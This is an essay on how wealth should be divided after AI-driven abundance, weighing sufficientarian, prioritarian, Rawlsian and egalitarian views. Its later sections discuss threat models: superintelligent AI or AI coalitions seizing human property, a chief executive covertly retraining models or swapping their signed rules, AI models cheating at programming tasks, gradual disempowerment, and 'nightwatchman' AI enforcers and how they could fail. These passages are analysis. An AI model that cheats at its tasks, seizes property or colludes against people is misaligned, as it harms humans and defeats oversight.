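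If Amodei owned a single galaxy the size of the Milky Way, a tenth of it would contain 10 billion stars. If each star had one habitable moon, he could give every living person a moon from that tenth and have some left over.

In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders had each pledged to give away a larger share, 80 percent of their equity, which they can do without losing voting control of the company. If the owner of one galaxy gave away 80 percent of it, each living person would receive nearly ten stars. By the reasoning of Bostrom and colleagues, raising the share from 10 to 80 percent matters less than giving something at all.

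But neither pledge guarantees anybody a moon. A donor chooses the recipients, and a promise to help the less fortunate doesn't entitle any particular person to help. The timing matters too, because if the founders gave their shares to charities next year, the charities might sell them to pay for vaccines or AI safety research. This could do a great deal of good, but the buyers would then own the shares, and the people who received vaccines would have no claim on the galaxies those shares might eventually buy.

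With a legal right, people would know in advance what they were owed and could go to court if they didn't get it. The right would also cover people no donor happened to like. Bostrom and colleagues find it reassuring that the ten richest Americans have an average philanthropic rate of about 10 percent, twice the rate their example requires. But some of the ten may give very little, and a person who depended on one of those donors could go without even if the others gave generously.

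Mowshowitz would consider this distinction less important than it looks. He expects people without capital to live on charity or die once their labor is worthless, and he counts government benefits as charity because the recipients will have no leverage over whoever pays. If he is right, a legal right lasts only as long as powerful people choose to respect it. The right would still make a difference, because a legal income continues by default until someone repeals it, while a gift has to be made again each time.

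Private donors could help people whom governments leave out, in any country that let the money in. A law passed in Washington might cover only Americans, and a dictator might refuse to pay a minimum to his opponents. The poor would be safer with both private gifts and a government minimum than with only one of them.

### The case for stopping at enough

Some philosophers think that if everyone has a generous minimum and can count on keeping it, justice requires nothing more, however much the richest have.

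Harry Frankfurt's *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987) gives the best-known argument for this view. He imagines ten people who each need five units of a resource to survive, when only 40 units exist. If the units are divided equally, each person gets four and everyone dies, but an unequal division can save eight people. Frankfurt concludes that equality is not morally important in itself. In *On Inequality* (2015), he restates his alternative: "What is morally important is that each should have enough." Once everyone has enough, he sees no reason for special concern about whether some have more. Philosophers call this view sufficientarianism.

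Frankfurt says a person has enough money if they are content with what they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be, even though more might still benefit them. This standard is higher than bare survival. He also thinks that people who worry about equality compare their lives with other people's and lose sight of what they themselves need.

The leveling-down objection is a more direct challenge to equality. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, a lecture he gave in 1991, pointed out that we can make people equal by harming those who are better off. If someone in the grown town burned $500 million belonging to each of its ten richest residents, everyone would have $10 million. The town would be perfectly equal and $5 billion poorer, and no resident would be better off. Many people can't see any improvement in this, but those who value equality for its own sake have to admit that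 the fire improved the town in one way, even if they think it was terrible overall.

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, explains this reaction with what he calls the welfarist restriction. Leaving some people undeservedly worse off can't count in an outcome's favor unless it makes someone else better off. The restriction applies to choices that don't affect who will exist. It would allow a transfer from a rich resident to a poor one, because the poor one benefits, but would give the town no reason to burn money.

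Crisp then asks when we should favor the worse off. In his Beverly Hills case, we can give fine wine either to 10 rich people, whose well-being would rise from 80 to 82, or to 10,000 super-rich people, whose well-being would rise from 90 to 92. He finds it absurd to favor the first group just because they are worse off. In his view, our special concern for the worse off comes from compassion, and an impartial observer would feel compassion only for people whose lives weren't good enough. He suggests that above that threshold, we might try to produce as much well-being as possible.

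Mowshowitz wouldn't mind other people owning galaxies as long as he was rich and secure himself. He challenges egalitarians to explain why every human mind should have a right to roughly equal wealth if more capable AI minds have no such right. That question is harder for people who want equal shares than for people who want a guaranteed minimum, because extending a modest minimum to AIs would cost far less than extending equality to them.

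### Whether enough is all that people are owed

Sufficientarianism combines two claims that one can accept or reject separately. Farrelly (2007), in *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?*, summarizes Paula Casal's distinction between them in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough*. The positive thesis is that it is important for people to live above some threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further principles about distribution, such as equality, don't matter. Casal accepts that a threshold matters but argues that it can supplement, not replace, equality and priority for the worse off.

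The argument that abundance makes enforced equality unnecessary depends on the negative thesis, or something close to it. A simple tax example shows why that thesis is hard to accept. Suppose the town needs $90 million for a new observatory, and $5 million is enough for a good life. The council could collect $1 million from each of the ninety poorer residents, leaving each with $9 million, or $9 million from each of the ten richest, leaving each with $501 million. If distribution doesn't matter above the threshold, neither tax is fairer. Most people would think the first tax outrageous, although it leaves everyone with enough.

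Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, argues that the missing element is fairness, because it is bad for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. He imagines that his two daughters, Andrea and Becky, will both have wonderful lives, but Andrea will have slightly more of everything. She finds a $20 bill every week on her walk, while Becky walks just as often and never finds one. Becky doesn't envy her sister or need the money, but if Temkin saw a $20 bill on the path, he would cover it with his foot until Andrea had passed so that Becky could find it.

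The case of the daughters is a better test than wine in Beverly Hills. Temkin suspects that we don't really picture Crisp's rich as worse off than the super-rich, since a film star who earns $1 million per picture may live as well as one who earns $20 million. The wine example also makes us think of the millions of people elsewhere who have far less than either group. With the daughters, one sister is clearly worse off, and both clearly have enough. If you would leave the money for Becky, you don't think fairness stops mattering once people have enough.

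Crisp suspects that our concern for relative shares grew out of envy, which sympathy then extended to other people's situations. Temkin replies that egalitarians often feel guilty about their own good fortune, which they can hardly envy. He adds that they object to inequalities between ancient clan leaders and their followers, all of whom were much poorer than egalitarians today.

Temkin also separates fairness from compassion. Suppose John is miserable either because a falling branch hit him or because he knowingly made a foolish choice. Temkin would feel compassion for him in both cases but a stronger reason to help after the accident, because only the accident was unfair. In a rejoinder, Crisp attributes the difference to desert, arguing that John deserves less help if he chose foolishly. Desert may explain John's case, but neither of Temkin's daughters deserves the money more than the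 other.

Temkin accepts that leveling down makes things better in one respect and denies that this is absurd. Many people think it is bad if vicious sinners fare better than saints, even if punishing the sinners would not benefit the saints. If they are right, an outcome can be worse in some way without being worse for anybody. Temkin values many things besides equality, so he could deplore the fire in the town without denying that the division it left was fairer.

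On his view, how a gap arose also matters. A person who freely sold a galaxy for a beach house, knowing what the galaxy was worth, would have no complaint about owning less than the buyer, but the seller's children would, because they never made the choice.

### Where to set the threshold

Even people who think it is sufficient for everyone to have enough must decide how much is enough. Crisp tentatively suggests that eighty years of high-quality life might be enough for anyone. That is generous by present standards, but it would not seem so in a world where rich people lived for a million years. A committee defining a good enough life in 1800 would have left out anesthetics and antibiotics because nobody had them, but today we would think it cruel to deny someone either just because people once managed without them.

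We could fix the threshold now or let it rise. A fixed threshold might mean letting people die at eighty when a cheap treatment could keep them alive for centuries. If the threshold rises with what is possible, no amount of resources will ever be enough to meet it. If it rises with what other people have, the minimum becomes a limited form of equality. For example, a minimum set at a tenth of the average would guarantee everyone a quarter of a galaxy if the average were 2.5 galaxies.

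Small differences in the threshold can also have large effects. In one of Crisp's examples, the threshold is 25, one person is at 22 and a large group is at 26. We can either raise the one person to 24 or raise everyone in the group to 100. His principle requires us to help the one person, however large the group is. If the threshold were 21, nobody would have priority and we would help the group.

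Crisp also considers a contented dog whose well-being is 3 and a thousand people in pain at 6. If the threshold is 5, his principle favors giving the dog better biscuits over relieving the people's pain, and he is willing to take that conclusion seriously. The case may become less far-fetched if technology creates minds with far richer lives than ours. To them, a happy person with a moon might seem as limited as the dog seems to us. We would then have to decide whether that person already had enough or was entitled to become something else.

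Several philosophers have tried to make the threshold matter less. Shields (2012), in *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, argues that our reasons to benefit people change, but don't disappear, once those people have enough. Cholewa, in *Sufficient Level and Beverly Hills*, responds to Crisp's case by proposing two thresholds, one of them static. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* points out that Casal's definition of the negative thesis rejects equality and priority but doesn't mention upper limits, so a sufficientarian could consistently support a maximum as well as a minimum. On any of these views, a high minimum might not settle whether one person may own a thousand galaxies.

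### Priority for the worse off

Parfit offered a way to favor the poor without valuing equality for its own sake. On the priority view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compared the badly off to people at high altitudes, who find it hard to breathe and would find it just as hard if nobody lived below them. In the same way, a badly off person has a stronger claim to help because of how badly off they are, and would have it even if nobody was better off.

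Parfit begins with a case from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who imagines having one healthy child and one with a painful disability. The family could move to a city where the second child would get special treatment, or to a suburb where the first would flourish. The suburb would benefit the first child more than the city would benefit the second, but Nagel thinks it may still be more urgent to help the second. The priority view supports this, up to a point, but implies that making the healthy child ill would be in no way good.

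Because logarithmic utility has diminishing returns, moving $1 million from one of the town's richer residents to a poorer one adds about 49 times as much to the poorer resident's well-being as it takes from the richer one's. The priority view gives that gain additional weight because the recipient is worse off. If a transfer wastes nothing, the priority view therefore supports taking from the rich until everyone is equally well off. It allows inequality mainly when redistribution would destroy resources or leave people with less reason to produce them.

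Crisp objects that many small benefits to the rich can outweigh large benefits to the poor. He supposes that each unit of well-being counts for 100 points if it goes to someone at level 1, and for one point less at each higher level. Raising ten people in agony from level 1 to level 51 is then worth 37,750 points. Giving 15,000 happy people a really good chocolate each, which raises them from 98 to 99, is worth 45,000. The number of happy people needed seems large today, but if settlers filled even one galaxy, there might be trillions of people who could receive such a small benefit.

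John Rawls's difference principle, from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), allows inequalities only if they make the worst-off group as well off as possible. Under this principle, no number of small pleasures for happy people, such as chocolates, can outweigh relief for the worst off. But even a tiny benefit to the worst off also takes precedence over a huge benefit to people who are only slightly better off.

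Suppose the town's ten richest residents still run its expansion, and would work less if they had to share the proceeds. The town has three options:

| Arrangement | Town's total wealth | Each of the 90 poorer residents | Each of the 10 richer residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honor existing claims | $6 billion | $10 million | $510 million |
| Tax and share some of the gains | $5 billion | $30 million | $230 million |
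| Divide everything equally | $2.5 billion | $25 million | $25 million |

If $10 million is enough, all three options satisfy a sufficientarian. Rawls would choose the tax, because it gives the poorer residents the most. Adding up everyone's well-being on a logarithmic scale also favors the tax, and giving priority to the worse off would strengthen the case. Temkin would think equal division the fairest, but he could still prefer the tax overall, because it leaves everyone richer.

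A guaranteed minimum and the difference principle are therefore very different policies, although both focus on the people at the bottom. With a minimum of $10 million, the town could stop after honoring existing claims, whereas the difference principle would require it to keep raising the lowest holding as long as it could.

### Who makes inequality necessary

Rawls's defense of inequality has much in common with the argument from abundance. In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality Revisited*, Fisher and McClennen (2011) follow the philosopher Brian Barry in dividing it into two stages. The first is that people don't deserve their talents, so a just society should start from an equal division. The second is that if some unequal division would make everyone better off, it would be irrational to insist on equality.

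Rawls measures improvement from an equal division, while the argument from abundance measures it from the present, unequal one. Rawls's argument also doesn't justify every change that benefits everyone. Fisher and McClennen stress that it selects only the most equal of the divisions in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. They doubt that it would allow one group to have eight times as much as another simply because both had gained. In the town, honoring existing claims gives the rich 51 times as much.

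G. A. Cohen, who also criticized Nozick's proviso, thought that even Rawls allowed too much inequality. In *The Pareto Argument for Inequality* (Cohen, 1995), he asked what happens if the higher output can also be divided equally. In the town, dividing everything equally gives each resident $25 million, and the tax gives the poor $30 million and the rich $230 million. But if the rich worked as hard as they would under the tax and shared the whole $5 billion equally, everyone would have $50 million. This would preserve equality and give everyone more than the original equal division, and the poor would also have more than under the tax.

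*Cohen on Justice and Equality reading group (late entrant)* (2009), a post on the blog Crooked Timber, summarizes Cohen's point that inequality helps the less talented only because the talented are unwilling to work harder without extra pay. Cohen had developed the idea in lectures published as *Incentives, Inequality, and Community* (1992), partly in response to Margaret Thatcher's government, which had defended lower taxes on high incomes by saying they would eventually help the poor.

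Cohen compared rich people who defend their own high pay as necessary for the poor to a kidnapper. The kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, and that this child will be returned only if the parents pay, so they should pay. A friend could give the parents this advice in good conscience, but the kidnapper can't, because he is the reason they have to pay. Cohen thought these rich people are in a similar position, because they are the ones who make their high pay necessary.

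Fisher and McClennen answer that if the town could reach $50 million each, it could also reach a division in which the rich had somewhat more and the poor still had $50 million. It would be irrational to refuse that. But if the extra wealth comes from the rich working even harder, Cohen can ask again why they won't share it. He accepts that a few inequalities don't depend on anyone's will, but expects them to be much smaller than those Rawls and Barry would allow.

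A stronger reply is that people should be free to choose their work. Barry argued that a society could get talented people to work at equal pay only by some mixture of coercion and moral pressure. Cohen believed that freedom, equality and the benefits of high output could go together if people had sufficiently egalitarian motives. Thrasher and Hankins (2013) reply that we can't always have all three. If a talented surgeon would rather be a gardener, equal pay gives her no financial reason to operate, and forcing her to would violate her freedom. Cohen counted the burdens of work, so he could accept extra pay that only made up for an exhausting job, but not extra pay for having a rare talent.

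### When machines do the work

Full automation removes most of this dispute. If machines do the surgery, the surgeon can garden and patients will still get their operations. Nobody has to work for less than they want, so equal division no longer threatens anyone's choice of occupation. Nobody needs to offer a high salary to a machine with no interests of its own. If the town's machines would produce the whole $6 billion regardless of who owned the results, an equal division would give each resident $60 million. Cohen's equal division at the higher level would then be possible without any change in human motives.

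The difference principle would then support equality too. In the earlier table, Rawls would choose the tax over equal division because the rich would produce less under equal division. Once production no longer depends on the rich, he loses that reason to let them keep more, and the highest possible minimum is an equal share. Philosophers who disagree about incentives today might therefore agree about how to divide the output of machines, unless dividing it had large costs.

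Some incentives would still matter, because somebody has to decide what the machines make and how much to reinvest. Trammell and Patel argue that robots will work just as hard whatever the tax rate, but Mowshowitz objects that taxes would change the instructions robots get from their owners or from the AIs directing them. An owner who expected to lose every new galaxy might build palaces instead of spacecraft. A community could avoid this by letting a public fund make the investments, though the fund might make worse ones.

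Owners could also refuse to run the machines unless they kept most of the proceeds. That would bring back the kidnapper's argument in a purer form, because a surgeon who asks for higher pay is offering her own work, while an owner offers only permission to use the machines. If the AIs could own property and refuse tasks, they might make similar demands, and whether equality was possible would depend on what they wanted.

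The strongest remaining argument from incentives is that, before automation, investors and engineers may develop superintelligent AI partly because they expect to own what it produces. Without that expectation, abundance might take longer to arrive. But this shows only that the reward must be large enough to get them to do the work. A person who would build the machines for one galaxy doesn't need a thousand. Rewards that large might even do harm if they led companies to race and neglect safety.

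If a government had already promised developers more, it might have a duty to keep that promise even after the incentive was no longer needed. That duty would be a reason to honor an existing claim, separate from the argument that the inequality benefits the poor.

### One moon beside a thousand galaxies

Suppose Ivy has a moon and Hugo has a thousand galaxies like the Milky Way. Ivy's moon is the size of ours and as far from a Sun-like star as ours is from the Sun. It receives 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts of sunlight, nearly 700 times the power humanity uses now. The law guarantees her the moon, she has excellent health care, and Hugo can't harm her. Neither of them did anything to deserve the difference, and machines do all the work.

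The table compares four arrangements, with energy as the measure of wealth. It assumes logarithmic utility and so counts doublings.

| Arrangement | Change for Ivy, in doublings | Change for Hugo, in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Leave things as they are | 0 | 0 |
| Hugo gives Ivy one galaxy | +71 | −0.001 |
| Each has 500 galaxies | +80 | −1 |
| Hugo loses everything except one moon | 0 | −81 |

Ivy and Hugo would both be far richer under any of the four arrangements than anyone alive today, so each arrangement is a Pareto improvement on today's world. But none of the other three is a Pareto improvement on the first, because Hugo loses something in each. The Pareto test therefore can't show which of the four is best.

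Frankfurt would not object to leaving things as they are if Ivy could reasonably be content with her life. Mowshowitz would probably agree, since Ivy is rich and safe.

On Crisp's view, Ivy has no special claim as the worse-off person if she is above his threshold. But if we should then produce as much well-being as possible, we should still move the galaxy from Hugo to Ivy, because it would do vastly more for her than for him. The argument from abundance uses logarithmic utility to suggest that small shares are nearly as good as large ones, but here the same assumption supports redistribution even among people who have enough. We can avoid this conclusion only by assuming that Ivy has no use for a galaxy, in which case Hugo presumably has little use for his thousandth.

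A believer in priority would also move the galaxy, with even more confidence, and would then divide the rest equally unless the transfers wasted too much. Rawls's principle leads to the same division, because 500 galaxies is the highest minimum the two can have. Cohen would add that Hugo can't defend his larger share by threatening to switch off the machines. None of them would see any point in taking Hugo's galaxies if nobody else got to use them.

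Temkin would say that Ivy's situation is unfair even though she lacks nothing, and that giving them 500 galaxies each would be fairest. He would consider the last arrangement fairer than the first but could still reject it because of everything it destroys. If Ivy had once owned 500 galaxies and knowingly traded them to Hugo for a moon she loved, he would see no unfairness to correct.

Ivy's moon can also support her only while its star shines, which is about 10 billion years for a star like the Sun. After that, she will be cold and poor by any standard. If she is still alive and the minimum is guaranteed, even a strict sufficientarian will want someone to give her another star, and Hugo could do so because he has 100 trillion.

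## Whether small holdings would be safe

Ivy can enjoy her moon because, in the example, the law protects it and Hugo can't harm her. In reality, somebody would have to keep both of these true for an extremely long time. A small owner with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of losing their holdings, whether to a thief, a coup or a change in the law, would have a 37 percent chance of still owning them after 1,000 years and almost no chance after 10,000. To have an even chance of keeping her moon for the 10 billion years its star shines, Ivy would need a yearly risk below one in 14 billion.

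Superintelligent AI might take all human property for itself. Or it might respect human law while the richest human owners use their wealth against the poorest.

### Whether AI would respect human property

In January 2026, Lermen argued that human property rights were very unlikely to survive superintelligence. On this view, property rights are entries in government databases that hold only while somebody powerful enforces them. The Aztecs had plenty of gold, but the Spanish had better weapons and took it. A superintelligent AI would have a similar advantage over humans. It could keep the universe for itself or give it to people who might later replace that AI with another. Even an AI that honored contracts could persuade people to sign away everything they owned.

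Mowshowitz collected similar remarks from others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent AI for more than two decades, compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card in crayon and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doesn't see why anyone assumes ownership would survive a change this large, since historically it hasn't.

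These comparisons show that a much stronger party can ignore property rights, but the Spanish also wanted the gold. Whether AI would want human property depends on what its developers train it to do and whether the training works.

Alexander agrees that if AI doesn't do what its makers intend, nobody will get anything. But AI that followed its developers' rules, including a rule to obey the law, could leave present ownership in place. He thinks those rules would be hard to subvert. A chief executive who wanted the AI to serve him would have to replace the company's safety researchers with people who were loyal and extremely competent. He would then have to retrain every important model, probably over several months, without anyone alerting the government. Alexander compares this to a hospital director trying to get the hospital to poison the patients he dislikes.

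One reader replied that AI models cheat at programming tasks, so they haven't really absorbed their rules. Another asked whether a whole company might take over the world, even if its chief executive couldn't take over the company. Alexander's argument makes it plausible that present ownership would carry over, but only if alignment succeeds and no small group takes control of the result.

### Why machines might keep the law

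Hanson (2009), in *Prefer law to values*, thought people should worry less about machines' values and more about whether machines obey the law. Someone choosing a foreign country to retire to would look for low prices and little crime rather than study a survey of its citizens' values. Humans will be like that retiree once machines can do everything better than people. If the machines settle their own disputes under the same law, Hanson expects human savings to buy a "comfortable if not central place" in the new world.

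The safety of small holdings depends greatly on whether the machines use the same law as the small holders. A country could more easily rob its pensioners if their savings came under a separate law that nobody else relied on, because doing so wouldn't make everyone else's savings unsafe.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes tying the two together by letting AIs earn wages and own property. (He is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.) His main example is Alaska, where private and state property is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take it, and they would win any war that followed. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't is that everyone would then wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. On AXRP, he pointed to Russia after the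 Bolsheviks seized its land and factories, when industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent, though a civil war also caused some of that collapse.

The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that Alaskans produce things and humans eventually wouldn't. He said AIs could agree to cut out everyone who does no useful work, and the AIs still working would have nothing to fear. Assadi answered that each kind of AI can expect better ones to replace it someday. An AI that helped rob the useless would set a precedent that others could later apply to its own savings. Filan accepted that this might work as long as AI kept improving.

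The temptation to rob humans also depends on how much they still own. Suppose a coalition of AIs has linear values, owns a tenth of everything, and would lose it all if an attempt to seize the rest failed. The attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If the coalition already owns 99 percent, the chance must be above 99 percent. Humans would therefore be in the most danger while they still owned nearly everything but could no longer defend it. Mowshowitz notes that when people lost their power but kept a large part of the wealth, others often seized it. Small holdings would tempt AIs less, though a coalition certain to win would have no reason to leave even those alone.

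Assadi admits that his argument fails if a single AI suddenly surpasses everyone, because then there are no other owners to alarm. It also fails if AIs coordinate so well that they don't need property rules, or if they settle on a rule that protects only AIs. He thinks all of this is unlikely if AIs of many kinds join the economy gradually, as partners and competitors of human firms. Amazon already operates in the same economy as people who sell ice cream on the beach without taking their carts, even though it is much better organized than they are.

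Assadi's hardest case is Tasmania, whose people had lived apart from the rest of the world for about 12,000 years when Europeans arrived around 1800. The two societies shared no legal system, and the settlers found no Tasmanian authority to negotiate with. The settlers killed many of the islanders in a short war and removed the survivors to a penal colony. Assadi concludes that humans would be at greatest risk if a powerful society of AIs appeared suddenly. His proposal therefore depends heavily on his estimate, made at the start of 2026, of a 5 to 10 percent chance that better software alone would cause an explosion in AI capability.

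Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, also want AIs to be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Without such rights, they argue, humans and AIs would each do best to disable the other first, even though both would lose from the conflict. Trade would give them a reason to hold back. But their argument, unlike Assadi's, assumes that AIs will want human labor, which full automation would make worthless.

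### Losing ownership without a theft

As Mowshowitz warned, AIs that can own property may come to own most of it by legal means. Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, compares humanity after automation to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, but the fastest growth came from factories and railways, and much of the new wealth went to people who had started with little. Within 100 or 200 years the aristocracy had lost its dominance, in many countries without violence. Millidge expects AI to create new kinds of capital too, which human investors may not recognize in time.

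Even small losses would add up. The table assumes that a fixed part of the human share passes to AIs every time the economy doubles.

| Part of the human share lost at each doubling | Human share after ten doublings | Human holdings, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 926 times as large |
| 10% | 35% | 357 times as large |
| 50% | 0.1% | The same |

Millidge guesses that established owners in past economies have kept less than half of the value created. He doesn't say how much growth it takes for them to lose the rest, and he thinks it plausible that almost everyone will live in great abundance while the human share shrinks toward zero.

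One reader of the LessWrong version of *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still rich on average. Another replied that this ignores the families that revolutions and land reforms wiped out. A third questioned the comparison with aristocrats, who had to rely on managers and workers with aims of their own. People with well-aligned AI would have managers who worked entirely for them, so they might keep most of what they started with.

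*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a similar loss of influence across the economy, culture and government, as AI replaces people in one role after another without any sudden takeover. The paper calls this disempowerment relative if people still get richer while AIs make more and more of the decisions, and absolute if people struggle to afford necessities because AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

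The argument from abundance could still hold under relative disempowerment, but not under absolute disempowerment. If someone's income rises 100-fold while the price of energy rises 1,000-fold, they can buy only a tenth as much energy as before. Ivy would be safer than a person with a cash income, because she owns her sunlight and doesn't have to buy it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this kind for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. This is a fair objection to the forecast, but it doesn't help defend the argument from abundance, since a thousandfold expansion probably requires the same uninterrupted progress.

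### How wealth becomes power

Even if AI remains under human control and the law survives, large owners could try to change the law in their favor. In *Property and Political Power*, Claassen (2021) calls property that its owner is free to invest "discretionary property" and argues that only this kind can bring political power. Ivy lives on her moon and has little to invest, but Hugo could live in luxury on one galaxy and use the other 999 to influence everyone else. Claassen also draws on Jeffrey Winters, who argues that liberal democracies are oligarchies in which the rich rely on the state to protect their property instead of defending it themselves.

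Growth doesn't reduce this advantage, because political influence depends on how much each side spends compared with the other. If every resident of the hypothetical town spends 1 percent of their holding on an election, the ten richest together spend 5.7 times as much as the other ninety. After thousandfold growth, the rich spend $51 million and the others $9 million, so the ratio is still 5.7. A law that limited each person to $50,000 would reverse the advantage, since the rich could then spend $500,000 and the others $4.5 million. But the town would have to pass that law before the rich could block it.

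The rich could also use force. Rulers have always needed soldiers willing to obey them. When Soviet hard-liners tried to seize power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that a state or ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without any popular support.

Direct control of AI might matter more than money. In *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario that Alexander helped to write, the richest tycoons still rank below the few people who control the AI systems. Control doesn't have to follow ownership, as the voting rights of Anthropic's co-founders show. One of Lermen's readers described how a chief executive might take over an AI through steps that each looked harmless. The executive could keep a copy of the digital key that proves the AI's rules are genuine, then publish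 new rules at the last moment.

### When nobody needs your work

Today ordinary people have some protection that doesn't depend on anyone's generosity, because employers and governments need their labor. About 60 percent of American economic output has gone to workers for more than a century, according to Kulveit and colleagues. A government that mistreats its workers loses taxes and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence does as much as voting to keep states roughly in line with what people want. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have little reason to care whether its citizens had a voice.

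If the ninety poorer residents do most of the town's work, they can bring the town to a halt by going on strike. After full automation, a strike would not disrupt the town because machines would do the work.

People with small holdings might still live comfortably. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* calculates that if American billionaires' wealth doubled 16 times, 1 percent of it would be enough to give everyone on Earth $500,000. But the recipients could do little if the billionaires later changed their minds.

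Trammell and Patel accept that labor will lose its bargaining power, and they think preserving jobs just to maintain that power is hopeless. But they believe people could still keep democratic control. They argue that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them, and that AI may spread the ability to destroy very widely. Though they don't want anyone to hold the world hostage, they think a society could deliberately give its citizens enough power to demand a say. They compare this to people who no longer do physical work staying fit by going to the gym.

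According to Mowshowitz, Kulveit objected that humans would lose their share of useful military power along with their share of capital. Their threats would then stop working, and they would lose control of the state. In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, Kulveit complains more broadly that economists change a few numbers in their models and assume the structure of society stays the same.

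Kulveit seems to be right about physical threats. If each of eight billion people could release a deadly virus and one in a billion did so every year, there would be eight attacks a year. Any society that survived this would need very good defenses, which would also make the threats useless as a way to demand a say. Trammell and Patel don't describe any source of leverage apart from spreading the ownership of capital. Citizens might do better to use the power they have now, before their labor loses its value, for instance by insisting that military AI refuse illegal orders.

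### Defense against a richer neighbor

Drexler expects technology to protect the weak more reliably than bargaining power could. He thinks AI could help people build defenses that even a much richer rival couldn't overcome, so people could be secure without being equally rich.

Encryption already lets people with few resources protect their secrets from a much richer attacker. Each additional bit in a secret key doubles the work of guessing it, so 40 more bits cancel out a trillionfold advantage in computing power. Nobody has found anything comparable for physical defense, where a richer attacker can usually send more missiles or robots.

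Suppose physical defenses are good enough that an attacker needs 100 times the defender's resources to win. Each of the town's ten richest residents has 51 times as much as a poorer neighbor, so one of them could not defeat that neighbor alone, but two together could. The ninety poorer residents would be safe if they defended one another, because the ten rich residents combined have less than six times as much as the ninety combined.

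These margins would shrink if the rich residents' holdings grew one percentage point a year faster. After about 67 years, one rich resident could overpower one poorer resident. After about 290 years, the ten rich residents could overpower all ninety poorer ones. Unless defense works like encryption, it would have to keep improving as the gap widened.

### An enforcer on every probe

Even if every star system could hold off its neighbors, its owner might not be safe. Forethought points out that a single reckless civilization might be able to destroy everyone else. Some physicists suspect, for example, that empty space isn't in its most stable state. Triggering a change to a more stable one would destroy all matter inside a bubble that grew at the speed of light. Nobody knows whether this is possible. But if people settled 10²² stars and each settlement had a one-in-a-billion chance of doing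 something like it, about ten trillion settlements would do it, and punishing them afterward would be no use.

In August 2026, Forethought proposed putting a superintelligent "nightwatchman" on every probe that leaves the solar system. The name comes from Nozick's term for a state that only enforces contracts and protects people and their property. A supplement to *AI 2040* briefly mentions the same idea as a way to keep colonists from seizing stars that belong to others.

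The nightwatchman would always be more powerful than anyone in the new colony. It would monitor large factories and any new superintelligent AI, prevent a short list of extreme harms, and ensure that every departing probe carried a copy of the nightwatchman. The settlers could govern themselves in other matters.

It could also enforce agreements between galaxies. If an owner in Andromeda broke a contract, the other party in the Milky Way might not find out for 2 million years, and would keep honoring the contract until then.

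Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be perfectly reliable. Suppose any design has a 0.1 percent chance of containing a fatal flaw. If every nightwatchman has the same design, there is a 0.1 percent chance that they all fail. If people use 1,000 independent designs, they will almost certainly not all fail, but there is a 63 percent chance that at least one has a fatal flaw. One faulty nightwatchman might be enough to let somebody destroy the rest.

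The rules are another weak point, because a mistake in the first version could last forever if nobody can change them. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update them, for example after a vote, but whoever gained control of the updates would control every settled star. Forethought says it would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

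The nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. This would end the surveillance, but a small owner would then have no protection against a large one in the same galaxy.

### Living by someone else's permission

Even if the protections work and Ivy keeps her moon as long as its star shines, some egalitarians would still want to know whether she and Hugo live as equals. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson criticized theories that mainly aim to compensate people for bad luck. She thought egalitarians should try to end oppression and create a society in which people relate as equals, so that nobody has to grovel before a superior. She could let Temkin's luckier daughter keep her $20 bills if they gave her no authority over her sister.

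Anderson finds differences in income much less troubling once everyone has what they need to take part in society as equals. How much inequality she would accept depends partly on how easily the rich can turn money into status and political influence. A town with a strict limit on campaign spending could therefore allow larger fortunes than a town without one.

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, is also concerned more with power than with amounts. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. For Pettit, one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the stronger party to take the other's interests into account.

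A party can dominate others without ever interfering with them. Sparrow points out that even a pet with a kind owner is free to run and play only as long as the owner allows it. Pettit's practical test for freedom from domination is whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or any need to flatter.

Suppose Hugo gave Ivy her moon and could take it back. She would have to stay on good terms with him, even if he never thought of reclaiming it. But if the law protects her ownership and Hugo can't change the law, he doesn't dominate her, however many galaxies he owns. This is another reason to prefer a legal right over a gift, even when the donor is certain to keep giving.

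Some republicans think that private ownership of capital in itself leads to domination. Cordelli (2026), in *Capitalism, Alienation, and the Rule of None*, summarizes their two reasons: owners control other people's labor, and people without property must work for owners to live. Full automation would end both conditions, since nobody would work for anybody. But people without property would still need owners to support them and would have nothing to offer in return.

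Sparrow's argument is about superintelligent AI, and it applies equally to an AI that enforces equality. If an AI gave everyone 2.5 galaxies and stopped anyone from getting more, no person would be rich enough to dominate another, but everyone would depend on the AI. The same is true of Forethought's nightwatchman and any other AI powerful enough to guarantee existing claims.

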